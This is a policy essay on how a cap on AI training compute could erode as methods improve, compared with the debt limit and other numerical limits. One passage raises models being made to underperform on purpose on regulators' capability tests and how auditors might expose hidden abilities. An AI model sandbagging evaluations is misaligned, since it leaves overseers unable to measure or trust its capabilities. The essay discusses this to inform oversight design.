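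Voters would probably favor stricter limits. Kahn describes the public's view of AI as overwhelmingly negative, and Amodei attributes this to a "crisis of trust". But Klaassen, Klonick and Smith note that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaigns, and voters who dislike AI may still choose their representatives for other reasons. Their dislike would make it awkward for a legislator to vote openly for a higher cap, but it would do less to protect the cap from a rider in a thousand-page spending bill or a letter from the Attorney General.

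## How a compute cap can weaken without anyone raising it

If nobody changes a compute cap, it loosens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. Companies that dislike the cap may therefore not need a rider or a letter from the Attorney General to weaken it. The debt limit, by contrast, gets tighter every month that Congress ignores it, because the government keeps borrowing until the Treasury runs out of room under the limit.

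### The arithmetic of an unchanged cap

Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods, shows how quickly this happens. If C is the cap and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, then after t years:

effective compute allowed = C × g^t

Suppose that g is 3, so that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach a given level of ability. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow what 10^25 FLOP used to buy when:

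10^24 × 3^t = 10^25

t = log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years

Legislators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep the best permitted model at the same level of ability. The cap would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years.

An eroding cap would still slow AI down. Suppose that, without a cap, the compute used for the largest models would grow fourfold a year while methods improved threefold. Effective compute would then grow 144-fold in two years, compared with ninefold under a fixed cap. Companies would also find the cap more frustrating each year, because they could afford ever larger runs that it forbade. They could therefore put more pressure on the cap even as it did less to limit what their models can do.

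### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The study compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. It covered only pre-training, and its data ended in 2023.

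The latest published estimate is slightly lower, a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli (2026) reached it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by combining four earlier estimates. With g at 2.5, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would after two and a half years allow what once required 10^25. Across the range, this would take between 14 months and five and a half years.

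But this average is not ideal for judging a cap on training. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the cost of running models, because the aim was to estimate how much research a fixed stock of chips could do once AI systems were doing the research. That half comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given level of test performance had dropped five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, the paper attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better methods. The other half comes from three studies of training, one of them on image recognition. None covers post-training, which now accounts for much of the improvement in leading models.

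Estimates that try to include post-training are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain (range) | Years until 10^24 buys what 10^25 did (range) |
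|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older study | Pre-training | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.9) |
| Tadepalli | Running models and training them | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 2.5 (1.1 to 5.5) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.6 to 3.3) |
| Scher | All training, when catching up with earlier models | 20 (2 to 200) | 0.8 (0.4 to 3.3) |

The last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher picked a score on an index of ten widely used tests and recorded each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line through those models gives the yearly gain in compute efficiency at that score. He then repeated this for other scores. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Allowing for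 other evidence, he expected about 20-fold.

The results ranged from about twofold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. Many of the lines are based on only two or three models. One critic argued that a few models that reached high scores only by using huge amounts of compute had made the later gains look bigger. Scher removed two of them, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic still thought the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. Yet the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a gain of about 13-fold.

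Other researchers fit a statistical model to compute, performance and release dates together. This uses the data better but needs more assumptions. The older Epoch AI study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly untrue. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

### Whether a cap would slow the improvements too

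The formula assumes that methods improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had found that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published studies still left the total below a hundredfold.

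Most of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The switch and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

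If this research is right, much of developers' efficiency gain came from using known methods at increasing scale, and a cap that stopped the scaling would also stop much of the gain. Tadepalli calculates from a version of this research that the gains that don't depend on scale multiply efficiency by only about 1.1 a year. At that rate a cap would take about 26 years to loosen tenfold, and legislators could largely ignore the problem.

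Regulators probably shouldn't rely on the experiments' results for large models, which are extrapolated across five powers of ten from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP. The experiments also did not test better training data, which may be the main source of recent gains. According to Epoch AI, models improved a great deal in the year before its February article without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

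Training methods could also start to improve faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that finding better methods is mostly intellectual work, which AI systems may take over fairly early. Tadepalli simulated this with a fixed supply of chips, and AI progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of such an outcome. But a cap based on a steady threefold gain might be badly out of date within months if AI systems began to improve their own training.

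### What a count of training compute leaves out

A cap on training counts only some of the compute that makes a model useful. *Reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do better when they run longer. On some science and mathematics tests, the first such models gained about as much as they would have from ten times more training compute, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. A developer at the cap could therefore keep improving its results by using more compute each time someone used the model.

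Limiting the use of AI models would be much harder than limiting their training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. But he adds that a model that is dangerous only when it runs on a very large number of chips would need big data centres, which inspectors would already be watching.

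Developers can also keep training a model they already have. California's SB 53 deals with this by adding up the compute from the original training and all later changes, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would still leave some room to improve older models. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that is only 0.2% more compute, but a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, listed by Epoch AI, found that a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

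*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is another gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance but took only 3% of the compute to train. If a modern model could do as well, then under a cap of 10^24 FLOP a developer could nearly match a model trained with:

10^24 ÷ 0.03 = 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Usually only the small model's training counts, although the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Distillation is limited because it mostly passes on abilities that the larger model already has. This is one reason Scher distinguishes catching up with existing models from progress at the frontier. A cap set well below the best existing models, like the Institute's, might loosen very quickly until developers had caught up with those models, and then more slowly.

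### The gaps in SB 27

California's SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that goes to frontier R&D, so it would count experiments and AI agents that a cap on single training runs would miss. But it defines frontier R&D in terms of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption for smaller models one of the bill's two main weaknesses, along with the possibility that it may slow AI too little and too late.

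The exemption weakens the bill's waiting period most. A company would have to wait before using a new large model in its own R&D, but it could immediately use a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think methods are probably already improving fast enough for the new small model to outperform the older large models the company could still use. If companies could avoid the compute cap in the same way, the bill would do even less. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

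The same number affects which companies the bill covers. Only R&D spending on models above 10^25 FLOP would count towards the $1 billion test, so a company that moved enough of its work to smaller models might escape the cap altogether.

SB 27 would measure computing power in operations and let each developer choose how to count them. Suppose that a company has equal numbers of two kinds of chip, which are equally useful for its research, but that one kind is rated at twice as many operations per second. The company uses half of its chips for R&D:

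R&D on the lower-rated chips: 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 33%

R&D on the higher-rated chips: 2 ÷ (1 + 2) = 67%

The company could comply with a 40% cap simply by choosing which chips did which job. As Lifland and colleagues point out, companies with a wider mix of chips would have more room to do this, which is also unfair to the others.

A large developer could also let startups use its newest model for AI research without waiting. The startups' computing would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would still get the results, perhaps by buying a startup or just its findings.

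The Treasury can use extraordinary measures to stay under the debt limit, but the law defines them, auditors check them, and they run out within months. In the 18 months between the start of SB 27's cap and its first independent checks, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would let the same compute do about five times as much, and a tenfold gain would let it do about 32 times as much. By the time outsiders confirmed that companies had obeyed the cap, it could allow far more than legislators had voted for.

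Legislators could fix most of these problems before passing the bill by setting a single counting method, including work done by contractors and starting the audits on the first day. The exemption is harder to fix, because any threshold set at a fixed number of operations will go out of date.

### Limiting chips or shares of compute

Governments could instead control the chips. Barnett describes a system in which they would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track each new chip from the factory. This is feasible for now because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, and large data centres hold most of the computing power. Under this system, inspectors could see all kinds of training runs, including attempts to spread one run across many sites. They could also see how people used finished models, if necessary.

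Better methods would weaken this system too, though later. As developers learned to do more with less hardware, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

A cap on a share of computing power loosens as the company buys more chips, and better methods loosen it further, because each chip then does more research. Here Tadepalli's estimate is the right one to use, because the question is how much work AI systems can do on a given number of chips. If a company doubled its computing power in a year and efficiency rose 2.5 times, then:

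2 × 2.5 = 5 times as much automated research under the same cap

5% ÷ 5 = 1%

A regulator that wanted to hold the amount of automated research steady would have to cut a 5% cap to 1% after one year.

The government would not need to guess g in advance if it adjusted the shares after testing the newest models, as the AI Futures Project proposes. Companies might then make their models do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appeared. It would also bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data, since a company could otherwise use its customers' share of the compute to prepare its next model. Even a complete pause would not stop human researchers from finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

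### Scheduled cuts and bans on research

Legislators could also write the reductions into the law at the start. A cap that fell by two-thirds every January would keep up with a threefold yearly gain without another vote, and companies would have to persuade legislators to stop each cut. Choosing the rate would be difficult. If legislators assumed a threefold gain and the true gain was tenfold, the cap would allow 37 times as much effective compute after three years as it did at first. If the true gain was twofold, it would allow only 30% as much, and companies could fairly complain that the cap had become much stricter than intended.

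Congress has tried a falling schedule before. In 1985 it set deficit targets that were supposed to reach zero in six years, but it relaxed them after two.

A falling cap would also become harder to enforce by inspection. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in two years to keep pace. If it improves threefold a year, the cap would have to reach that level in a little over four years. Runs of that size need so few chips that inspectors could easily miss them. Lowering the cap can therefore offset better training methods for only a few years.

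That is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict the research itself. If nobody found better methods, g would stay close to 1 and the cap could stay where it was. Under the institute's draft agreement, inspectors would probably check large training runs against a list of methods that predate it and flag any newer ones. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

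Such a ban would be far more intrusive than a cap on compute. Inspectors can count chips, but a better training method may be an idea in someone's head or a few lines of code. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is more practical than it sounds because few people can advance the state of the art. But researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and governments might not let foreign inspectors into secret military programmes. Monitoring researchers would also be much less effective if AI systems learned to do the research. Even a partly effective ban would help by giving legislators more time between cuts to the cap.

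### The votes needed to lower a cap

Without scheduled cuts or an effective ban on algorithmic research, legislators would have to keep lowering the cap. To keep it from loosening by more than a factor of two, they would have to cut it about every seven and a half months if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and about every three and a half months if they became ten times as efficient. Congress has changed the debt limit a little less than once a year since 2001, even with the threat of default forcing it to act.

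People who want to raise the debt limit have to win a vote, whereas with a compute cap, the people who want restraint would have to win the votes. They would face opposition from companies that gain from delay, and would have no looming default to help them. In the Senate, 41 members could block a reduction in the cap. The cap would then continue to loosen even though no official had overridden it and every developer had obeyed it.

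Lowering the cap late would not undo the harm either. Barnett considers better training methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget them. The same goes for trained models. The best ones that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

California will soon consider AB 1, which would lower the compute threshold in SB 53 from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, as Mowshowitz explains. This would be the state's first such reduction, though the threshold is not a cap. If the change took effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did, it would roughly offset a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. If the yearly gain were tenfold, legislators would have to lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP.

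SB 27 could avoid some of these votes if, as Focal News reports, the state's emergency office would adjust the cap every quarter, which is often enough to keep up with most of the estimates. But the office would have to keep tightening the cap against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the state, and a director who wanted to help those companies could do so by leaving the cap unchanged.

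## Other numerical limits that held or gave way

Congress keeps raising the debt limit, but it has left some other numerical limits unchanged for decades, even when powerful companies wanted them changed. Six limits are useful comparisons for a compute cap. They cover skilled-worker visas, sulphur dioxide, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, government deficits in the European Union, borrowing in Germany and public debt in Denmark. We can compare them by what happens if nobody acts, who must agree to relax the limit, who would gain from relaxing it, and whether anyone can check compliance.

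### Skilled-worker visas

An H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreigner for a job that normally requires a degree. In 1990 Congress capped new H-1B visas at 65,000 a year. Employers first reached the cap in fiscal year 1997, during the technology boom, and reached it again in 1998, according to the *Report on H-1B Petitions* (2006) by USCIS, the US immigration agency.

Congress then passed two laws in two years that temporarily raised the cap. To soften opposition, the 1998 law charged employers $500 per visa to pay for training and scholarships for Americans (U.S. Senate, 2000).

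| Fiscal years | Cap on new H-1B visas |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 65,000 |
| 1999 and 2000 | 115,000 |
| 2001 to 2003 | 195,000 |
| 2004 | 65,000 |
| Since 2005 | 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees |

The annual cap on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in October 2003 without a vote, because the law that raised it had also set the date when the increase would end. Employers barely objected at the time, because the technology boom had ended and they needed fewer visas. *H-1B Cap* (2001) reports that officials had approved about 72,000 workers for fiscal year 2001 by 7 March, a pace that would have used about 166,000 visas over the full year. Employers used fewer than 80,000 in each of the next two years.

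Demand later recovered, but the cap did not change. A bill to raise it to 115,000, and possibly to 180,000 in later years, stalled in the Senate in June 2007 (Wasem, *Immigration*, 2007). The Senate passed a similar increase in 2013, but the House never voted on it. For fiscal 2026, employers entered about 344,000 eligible registrations for the 85,000 places, or about four per place.

The H-1B cap is the closest precedent for a compute cap. Congress can raise the number by ordinary law, rich technology companies want it to, and no crisis follows if it doesn't. But both failed increases were part of much larger immigration bills, which failed for other reasons. Congress might well have passed a higher H-1B cap as a separate bill, but supporters of the increase preferred to use it to attract votes for the larger bill.

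The cap also restricts employers less than it appears to, which is partly why it has survived. The immigration agency approved about 400,000 H-1B petitions in fiscal 2024, because renewals don't count towards the cap and universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt. Companies can also transfer staff from foreign offices or hire abroad. In 2008 and 2016, officials lengthened the period for which foreign science and engineering graduates may work without an H-1B visa, and neither change needed a vote in Congress.

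### Sulphur dioxide

In 1990 Congress also capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants to reduce acid rain. It aimed to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, or about half, as Stavins explains in *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading* (2005). The programme began in 1995 with the 263 generating units that polluted most for their size. It expanded to nearly all fossil-fuel power plants in 2000, and the final cap of 8.95 million tons applied from 2010.

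The government gave power companies allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Companies could use them, save them for later years or sell them. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and a company that exceeded its allowances had to pay more than $2,000 per ton and make up the excess the following year. An allowance usually cost less than $200 in the 1990s, so companies had little reason to cheat.

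Power plants got below the final cap three years early, and by 2010 they were emitting about 5 million tons. Congress never raised the cap. A company that found it too strict did not need to lobby Congress, because it could buy allowances from another company, burn coal with less sulphur, or install scrubbers, which remove the gas from the exhaust.

Trading usually gets most of the credit for making the sulphur dioxide cap tolerable, perhaps too much. NBER's *The Cap-and-Trade Sulfur Dioxide Allowances Market Experiment* summarises a study which found that trading saved about $250 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard achieving the same total cut. That was less than half of what earlier studies had estimated, and many plants were not complying in the cheapest way. Low-sulphur coal from Wyoming had become much cheaper to transport after Congress deregulated the railways, so power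 companies would probably have tolerated the cap even without a market.

The market collapsed. Regulators tried to tighten the rules in 2005, a court rejected their plan in 2008, and its replacement restricted trading between states. By 2012 an allowance cost less than a dollar. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, conclude that "what the government gives, the government can take away." But the companies that lost money had invested in emissions cuts, and they lost it because stricter rules had made the old cap irrelevant, not because anyone had lifted the cap to let companies pollute more.

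### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty that limits how much of certain chemicals each country may make and use. The most important were CFCs, which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. For each country:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments first agreed to halve CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

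The treaty's limits are easier to change than those of most treaties. If members can't reach consensus on a new schedule for a chemical already covered, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the rich and the developing countries. The change then binds all members without each having to ratify it. Members could use the same procedure to loosen the limits, but they have mostly tightened them. Substitutes were available, and some of the large companies that had made CFCs now sold the substitutes, so a stricter schedule brought them customers.

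Where substitutes were poor, governments asked for exemptions. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005. That year the United States obtained an exemption for 9,553 tonnes, about 37% of its 1991 consumption, for users such as strawberry and tomato growers. Each exemption lasted only a year, and growers had to show each time that they had no workable alternative. The exempted amount shrank steadily, and the last exemption, for 2016, covered less than 1% of the 1991 amount.

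Countries report their own figures, but scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

### The European Union's 3% deficit limit

EU governments agreed in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP and their debts within 60%. Neither number has changed since, because changing them would take the agreement of every member government. Judged only by whether the numbers stay the same, the EU's limits have survived far better than the American debt limit.

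However, governments have often ignored the deficit limit. Eleven of the 27 EU members had deficits above 3% in 2025, according to Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026). The *Compliance Tracker*, a database kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an official advisory body, compares each country's figures with the deficit limit and three related rules. From 1998 to 2021, countries complied in just over half of cases. Sweden and Denmark complied in at least two-thirds, while France and Italy complied in a third or less.

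A country that exceeds the limit can enter the excessive deficit procedure, in which other governments tell it to improve its budget and can eventually fine it. The finance ministers who decide on this may expect to face it themselves one day. In November 2003 they rejected the European Commission's proposal to act against Germany and France, and in 2005 they relaxed the rules. They tightened them in 2011, after the financial crisis, but in 2016 they set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. The EU suspended the rules during the pandemic and rewrote them again in 2024.

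No EU member has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026). That may soon change, because on 24 November the Commission proposed steps that could lead to sanctions against Bulgaria and Hungary, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'de 13 ülkenin bütçe disiplini mercek altında* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Mediapool went further and reported a proposed fine for Bulgaria in *ЕК предлага глоба за България заради несправяне със свръхдефицита* (2026). The Commission put the procedure on hold for the other eight countries under it, including France and Italy, as ACTMedia reported in *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case* (2026).

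Exceptions have also grown. Since 2025 an EU country may exceed its spending limits by up to 1.5% of GDP to pay for defence. Spain was the eighteenth country to use this escape clause, according to Agence Europe's *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility*. In June 2026 the Commission agreed to extend the clause to some energy spending, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*.

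Germany shows how this works. The European Commission's *Report prepared in accordance with Article 126(3)* (2026) forecast a German deficit of 3.7% of GDP for 2026 and found that higher defence spending fully explained the excess over 3%. Defence spending had risen by 0.8% of GDP since 2021, so:

3.7% − 0.8% = 2.9%, just within the limit

But Germany itself had planned a deficit of 4.2%:

4.2% − 0.8% = 3.4%, still over the limit

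Unless the German plan included more defence spending than the Commission expected, the conclusion depended on whose forecast officials used.

The limit has still had some effect. Lehtimäki and Kraemer (2026), in *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules*, cite research that found countries in the procedure improved their budgets by about one percentage point of GDP more than other countries did. They also cite a study in which the limit reduced both large deficits and large surpluses, so countries moved towards 3% from both sides. After the EU began to tolerate breaches of up to 0.5% of GDP in two related rules, the average shortfall of countries that broke those rules settled at about that level. Developers would probably also treat a margin for error in a compute cap as extra room.

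### Germany's debt brake

In 2009 Germany also wrote a stricter limit of its own into its constitution. This "debt brake" caps the federal deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, at 0.35% of GDP. Changing it takes two-thirds of both chambers of parliament, but an ordinary majority of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend it in an emergency.

The debt brake took full effect in 2016, and for several years it seemed to work. German public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, helped by strong growth and very low interest rates. The Bundestag suspended the limit for the pandemic in 2020 and for the next three years. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, parliament created a separate fund for the armed forces outside the limit. Potrafke (2023), in *The economic consequences of fiscal rules*, treats the fund as a prominent example of governments using extra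 budgets to get round a rule.

Germany's constitutional court was a stronger check than the EU's finance ministers. In November 2023, in a case brought by the conservative opposition, it stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The ruling contributed to the collapse of the governing coalition a year later.

The conservatives then won the election of February 2025 and almost immediately began loosening the debt brake. In the new Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left party would together have enough seats to block a constitutional amendment. So the conservatives recalled the outgoing Bundestag, which approved the change on 18 March by 512 votes to 206, a week before the new one first met. The upper house agreed three days later.

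The amendment left the figure of 0.35% in place but exempted defence and related spending above 1% of GDP. It also allowed a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over 12 years and let the German states run small deficits. With a GDP of about €4.3 trillion:

0.35% × €4.3 trillion = €15 billion a year under the original limit

€500 billion ÷ 12 = €42 billion a year from the new fund alone

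A single exemption therefore permits nearly three times as much borrowing as the limit itself, before any extra money for defence.

The two-thirds requirement protected Germany's debt brake from governments with only an ordinary majority. It no longer did so once Russia's war and doubts about American military support had convinced most of the main parties that the country needed to borrow. Fear of falling behind China could undo a compute cap in the same way.

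### Denmark's debt limit

Denmark has the only other national debt limit fixed as an amount of money, according to the Library of Congress' *The Danish Debt Ceiling Legislation* (2021). Parliament adopted the limit in December 1993, by 114 votes to 7, to avoid having to pass a new law whenever the government wanted to borrow. Congress created the American limit in 1917 for the same reason.

Denmark set its debt limit at 950 billion kroner when its debt was about 70% of that amount. It raised the limit to 2,000 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis, and has not needed to change it since. At the end of 2020 the central government owed 536 billion kroner, 27% of the limit. Even the wider public debt was 842 billion at the end of 2025, according to International Monetary Fund figures published in CEIC's *Denmark Forecast*.

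Jacob Kirkegaard, an economist quoted by U.S. News, said that Denmark set its debt limit so high that writing it into law had "no political impact". He thinks parliament raised the limit in 2010 because the debt was getting close to it, although the Library of Congress puts the debt that year at about 70% of the limit. The limit isn't what keeps Danish debt low. A separate law requires a balanced budget, and in 2025 Denmark ran a surplus of 2.9% of GDP.

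The same approach would buy very little time for a compute cap. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, the time until they reached the cap would be:

years = log(cap ÷ current largest run) ÷ log 4

With the margin Denmark chose in 1993, the cap would be 1.43 times the largest training run, and developers would reach it in about three months. With the margin Denmark had in 2020, they would reach it in about 11 months. A legislature could postpone a fight over a cap by setting it high, but on this trend the fight would come within a year, and the cap would restrain nobody until then.

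### Studies of fiscal rules

More than 100 countries now limit their deficits, debt or spending, and researchers have tried to measure whether such limits generally work. The best-known review, *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018), combined the results of 30 studies. Taken at face value, the studies suggest that having a limit reduces the deficit by 1.2% to 1.5% of GDP, according to *Do fiscal rules matter* (Brändle and Elsener, 2024).

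That is a large effect, but as with the American states' debt limits, cautious governments may be more likely to adopt rules. Suppose that, with or without a rule, a cautious country would run a deficit of 1% of GDP and a less cautious one would run 3%. If only the cautious country adopts a rule, someone comparing the two might conclude that the rule cut the deficit by two percentage points, although it changed nothing.

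Studies that tried to correct for this found smaller and less certain effects. Heinemann and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and an earlier version of their work reported that journal articles were more likely than working papers to contain statistically significant results. Each of these problems makes rules look more effective than they are. Once Heinemann and colleagues allowed for them, the effect was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards. The 30 studies therefore don't establish that the rules work, though the rules may still have some effect.

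Caselli and Reynaud studied fiscal rules in 142 countries from 1985 to 2015, as Brändle and Elsener describe. Cautious governments may be more likely to adopt such rules, so they used neighbouring countries' rules to separate the effect of a rule from that of caution. A country is more likely to adopt a rule if its neighbours have one, but the neighbours' rules should not directly affect its budget. After this adjustment, the average effect disappeared. Well-designed rules still helped, and moving from a weak design to a better one improved the budget by 0.6% of GDP. In the United States that would be about $190 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the current deficit.

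In 1999 Italy's central government imposed budget rules on municipalities, and two years later it relaxed them for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. This created something close to an experiment. Grembi and colleagues compared municipalities just above and just below that line, where the residents were presumably much alike. Deficits in the smaller ones rose by about 30% over four years, according to Potrafke. This result is probably more relevant to a compute cap than the studies of whole countries, because a government would impose the cap on companies that hadn't chosen it, as Italy's government did with the municipalities.

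A limit may also work better in a constitution than in ordinary law. Asatryan and colleagues found that, in up to 132 countries from 1945 to 2015, constitutional balanced-budget rules lowered debt by about 11% of GDP on average. They found no such effect for rules in ordinary law. But a country with enough support to amend its constitution may already be unusually determined to control its debt. Germany's experience since 2022 also suggests that constitutional protection has limits.

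Researchers still disagree about which rules work. Brändle and Elsener, who work for Switzerland's finance ministry, conclude that limits on deficits and spending work better than limits on total debt. Lehtimäki and Kraemer, one of whom works for the European Commission, studied 28 European countries and found that national deficit rules made little difference, while some debt rules helped. They credit the EU's own rules with a clear improvement. But López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou (2024), in *Do Binding Fiscal Rules Enhance Fiscal Stability*, found that only compliance with the EU's deficit rules made public finances more stable.

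Potrafke, whose survey had funding from a German pro-market campaign group, is more confident than most that rules reduce deficits. But he also describes a model in which rules can increase debt. If local governments doubt that the central government will enforce a rule, an unpunished breach confirms their doubts sooner, and they borrow more. AI companies might similarly conclude that a compute cap won't be enforced if a President ignored the first violation.

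### How the six limits compare

| Limit | If nobody acts | Who must agree to relax it | Who gains from relaxing it | How others can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B visas | Some employers go without workers | Congress, by ordinary law | Employers and foreign workers | The government issues the visas | Number held since 2005, with wide exemptions |
| Sulphur dioxide | Plants cut emissions or buy allowances | Congress, by ordinary law | Plants short of allowances | Monitors in chimneys | Held until stricter rules replaced it |
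| Montreal Protocol | The phase-out continues | Member countries, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | Users without good substitutes | National reports and measurements of the air | Tightened, with exemptions that shrank |
| EU deficit limit | Countries over 3% face a procedure that could end in fines | Every government for the number, finance ministers for enforcement | Governments that want to borrow | Official statistics | Number unchanged but often exceeded |
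| German debt brake | The government must cut spending or raise taxes | Two-thirds of both chambers, or a Bundestag majority in an emergency | Governments and those they spend money on | Budget figures and the constitutional court | Number unchanged, with very large exemptions |
| Danish debt limit | Nothing, because the debt is far below it | Parliament, by ordinary law | Nobody at present | Published debt figures | Raised when the debt grew, and never restrained borrowing |

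Six hand-picked cases can suggest why some limits hold, but they can't prove it. The three limits that held best differ from the others in several ways at once, and a different choice of cases might suggest a different explanation. Those three limits restrict companies or their products, while the other three restrict governments, which write their own rules. That alone might explain much of the difference, and it is mildly encouraging for a compute cap, which would also restrict companies.

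The limits on visas, sulphur dioxide and CFCs had a tolerable reversion outcome, because keeping them cost companies money but never threatened a sudden disaster. The European limits gave way mostly in recessions, a pandemic and a war, when keeping them looked dangerous. Keeping a compute cap would be tolerable in normal times, but that could change quickly in a military crisis. Germany took less than a month after an election to change its constitution and loosen its borrowing limits.

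**Available substitutes.** Power companies could switch to cleaner coal and refrigerator makers to other chemicals, so they had less reason to fight the limits. These substitutes also served the limits' purpose. The ways around the H-1B cap serve its purpose less well, because many bring in the kind of worker the cap keeps out. AI developers would have plenty of substitutes for training compute, but most produce the same capabilities that a cap is meant to delay. They would make the cap easier to keep in law but less effective. The exception would be work that a share-based cap deliberately leaves free, such as serving customers or safety research.

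Tradable sulphur dioxide allowances gave some power companies a reason to oppose a higher cap, since extra allowances would have lowered the value of their own. None of the main compute proposals includes trading, and it would suit them badly. If two companies of equal size could each use 5% of their computing power for frontier R&D, trading might let the leader use 8% and the other 2%. The total would stay the same, but the most advanced models would improve faster. Trading worked for sulphur dioxide because the main goal was to reduce total emissions, whereas the danger from AI may come from a single model.

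Cuts to sulphur dioxide and CFCs were scheduled years ahead, so companies knew when they would take effect, and the H-1B cap fell back on a date already in law. A schedule isn't enough by itself, because Congress relaxed the deficit targets it set in 1985. SB 27 apparently relies on quarterly reviews rather than fixed cuts.

Legislators could follow the H-1B example and make every increase in a compute cap temporary, so that companies would need to win another vote to keep it. Unlike the debt limit after a suspension, the H-1B cap returned to its old level when its increase expired, however many visas employers had used in the meantime. The rule would be practical for compute because a cap on new training runs wouldn't count past runs, whereas a debt limit covers existing debt.

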